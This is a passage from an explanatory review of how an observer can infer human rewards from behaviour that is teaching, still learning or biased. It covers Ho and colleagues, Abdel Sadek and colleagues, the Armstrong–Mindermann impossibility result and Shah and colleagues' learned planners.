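When she teaches, she is most likely to take the river road, although she prefers the ring road. A driver who cared only about time would hardly ever take the river road, so taking it shows her dislike of turns more clearly.

Ho and colleagues found this kind of behaviour in people. In a grid with three possible goals, 59 participants either collected a reward or showed a partner where it was. Those showing a partner approached the goal from the more informative side an average of 1.82 times out of 3, compared with 1.05 for the others. In another task, some coloured tiles were safe and others carried a points penalty. Participants who were teaching walked back and forth over the safe tiles. On average, they made 1.38 returns to squares they had already visited, compared with 0.10 for those who were not teaching.

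A standard IRL algorithm that made no allowance for teaching learned the rewards better from the teachers. This result may depend on Ho and colleagues' decision to allow only tile rewards of zero or below, which kept the algorithm from attributing a teacher's loops to positive rewards for safe tiles. An observer who fitted weights freely to the teaching driver's choices would conclude that she dislikes a left turn almost three times as much as a minute of driving.

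*Literal or Pedagogic Human?* (2019) compares two mistakes that a robot can make: taking a teacher literally, and assuming that someone is teaching when she isn't. It treats the person and the robot as partners who share a payoff, and proves that the second mistake is always worse. A literal robot is the best partner for a person who is just doing the task, so she can do no better with a robot that expects teaching. A teacher, by definition, chooses the demonstrations that work best for a literal robot, so that robot does at least as well with a teacher as with an ordinary demonstrator. A robot that doesn't know whether the person is teaching should therefore assume that she isn't. The proof covers only teachers who have a literal learner in mind and teach it as well as possible.

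### Demonstrators who are still learning

A newcomer to a city takes roads she will later avoid. In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026), Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues study an observer who sees the actions of such a learner but not her rewards. They make two alternative assumptions about how she learns.

One assumption is that the demonstrator has *no regret*, meaning that her average loss compared with always acting optimally shrinks towards zero. The observer can then do almost as well as she does by copying her most recent action in each situation, but can't learn the rest of her reward. For example, someone who takes the motorway every day has no regret whether the motorway is the best road or all roads are equally good, so the observer can't tell which is true.

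The other assumption is that she chooses with exponential noise according to her current estimates, and that these approach the truth quickly enough. The observer can then count how often she takes each option over the whole record and infer the reward that would produce those frequencies. Suppose the ring road is a minute slower than the motorway, but for her first 20 trips she thinks it is a minute faster. At β = 1, the observer will estimate the difference at 0.57 minutes on average after 100 trips, and at about 0.95 after 1,000.

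Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that the average error shrinks in this way. The result also holds for tasks with many states if the observer gives less weight to rarely visited states. The observer has to know β, and the guarantee is weak if the demonstrator almost never takes some of the options. They concede that the exponential poorly describes people with limited abilities, since it requires the demonstrator to eventually estimate every value correctly.

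### Why behaviour can't separate wants from errors

All these methods assume that people err in a specific way. An observer might prefer to learn from the data how they err. Armstrong and Mindermann consider the best case, in which the observer knows exactly what the person would do in every possible situation. She looks for a reward and a *planner* (their term for a behavioural model) that together produce those actions.

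The argument begins by showing that any reward can fit the observed behaviour, because for every reward there is a planner that ignores it and outputs that behaviour. Whatever a machine does on the person's behalf, its loss is at least half the largest possible under some reward that fits her behaviour. Watching her in more environments reduces the ambiguity from potential shaping, but it doesn't help here, because the observer already knows what she would do in all of them.

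An obvious response is to prefer simple explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann measure complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the planner and the reward. Any pair that fits also contains the person's behaviour, since applying the planner to the reward generates it. No pair can therefore be much simpler than the behaviour itself. But a few extra lines of code are enough to turn a description of the behaviour into a pair that fits, so some absurd explanations are among the simplest. For a driver who always takes the fastest open road, the candidates include:

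| Reward | Planner | What a machine maximising the reward would do for her |
|---|---|---|
| −1 per minute | Always picks the best option | Take the fastest road |
| +1 per minute | Always picks the worst option | Take the slowest road |
| 1 for whatever she would do, 0 otherwise | Picks the highest immediate reward | Copy her |
| 0 for everything | Follows a fixed list of what she does | Anything at all |

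If the motorway closes, all four predict that she will take the ring road.

The second row is the most troubling because the same trick works on the true explanation, however complicated that is. If we negate the reward and have the planner negate whatever reward it receives before planning, the two minus signs cancel. The behaviour is identical and the program is barely longer, so we can't use simplicity to distinguish what a person wants from its exact opposite. In the exponential model, the trick replaces β × r with (−β) × (−r), and only the assumption that β is positive rules it out.

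Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the true explanation is considerably more complex than the absurd ones. It would have to specify, for instance, why anchoring seems to affect what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. It would also have to settle which choices count as errors. People from different cultures disagree about this, and individuals even contradict their own earlier answers. The argument about opposite rewards doesn't depend on this conjecture.

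The result depends on the programming language, since someone could design one in which the true explanation is a single character. Armstrong and Mindermann assume a language in which simple operations such as changing a sign are short to write. Counting computing time as well as length doesn't remove the problem.

Examining the person's brain activity might help, because the argument concerns only behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann describe a poker player who calls with a strong hand. She may want the money and have worked out from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter her opponent by losing, and have judged from his confidence that he has the better hand. The two thought processes differ even though the action is the same. But to tell them apart, an observer has to know which part of her brain represents the chance of winning, and that also requires interpretation.

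### Learning the errors with some help

Shah and colleagues accept the impossibility result and ask how few extra assumptions the observer needs. They assume that people plan the same way in similar environments, and also either that the observer knows the reward in some of the tasks or that people are close to optimal.

Their planner is a neural network that takes a map and a reward and returns a policy. When the rewards were known for 7,000 examples of a person's behaviour, they trained the planner on those examples, then held it fixed and searched for the rewards that explained 1,000 more. When they instead assumed that the person was near-optimal, they first trained the network to imitate a simulated optimal planner, then adjusted the planner and the rewards together to fit the person's behaviour. For comparison, they also assumed that the person was optimal or noisily optimal, using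 the same kind of network without adjusting it.

The experiments used six kinds of simulated person on grids, one unbiased and five with the biases described earlier, each with and without exponential noise. The table gives the average share of the maximum true reward that the observer could earn.

| How the observer models the person | People without noise | People with noise |
|---|---|---|
| Network, assumed optimal | 87% | 47% |
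| Network, assumed noisily optimal | 75% | 85% |
| Network, learned from known rewards | 87% | 92% |
| Network, learned from a near-optimal start | 87% | 86% |
| Exact planning, assumed nearly optimal | 96% | 48% |

Known rewards helped most when people were noisy and discounted hyperbolically. The result was almost 99%, compared with about 76% when the observer assumed noisy optimality. Starting near optimality helped less. It did about as well as the better of the two fixed assumptions in each column, so its main advantage is that the observer doesn't need to know whether people are noisy.

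Shah and colleagues conclude that planning with a network instead of exactly hurts performance far more than learning the demonstrator's biases helps. This is true for demonstrators without noise, where exact planning scored 96%. With noisy demonstrators, exact planning did far worse than the learned planners, probably because it was set up for much less noise than there was. Shah and colleagues didn't test an exact planner with a fitted β, which might have done better than all of these.

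When they left out the near-optimal start and adjusted an untrained planner together with the rewards, the observer earned less than 3% of the maximum reward, yet this version predicted behaviour best. For an optimal person on new grids with the same rewards but different walls, it predicted 72% of actions correctly, compared with 64% for the version with the near-optimal start. Exact planning predicted only 26% of that person's actions but earned 98% of the maximum reward. An observer who chose the method with the best predictions would therefore have chosen the one that earned the least. Grids often have several equally good moves, which makes actions hard to predict, but the impossibility argument would lead one to expect this reversal.

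### What the observer has to know

Every method here links behaviour to reward by an assumption that behaviour alone can't confirm. They differ in what the observer has to supply.

| Method | What it replaces | What the observer has to know or assume |
|---|---|---|
| Exponential model | Nothing | Better options are more likely, and errors are otherwise random |
| Evans and colleagues | Constant discounting and full knowledge | Which biases and false beliefs are possible, and how each affects choices |
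| Reddy and colleagues | Correct beliefs about what actions do | The rewards in several tasks, and that beliefs are the same in the others |
| Zhi-Xuan and colleagues | Complete planning | The possible goals, and roughly how the person searches for a plan |
| Ho and colleagues | Acting only to do the task | That the person is teaching, and what kind of learner she has in mind |
| Abdel Sadek and colleagues | Fixed knowledge of the rewards | That she learns quickly enough and, to recover the full reward, β |
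| Shah and colleagues | The whole planning rule | That she plans alike across tasks, and either some rewards or that she is nearly optimal |

Modelling a named bias helps only if the person has it. Learning the errors from known rewards avoids the need to name the bias in advance, and in the experiments of Shah and colleagues it gave the best results for noisy people. But those people were simulated, so their rewards were known. With real people, a researcher can assign a goal, as Reddy and colleagues did when they told players where to land, but must assume that the players are trying to reach it. Nobody can assign what a person wants from her career or her friendships, and her errors there may differ from the ones she makes in a game.
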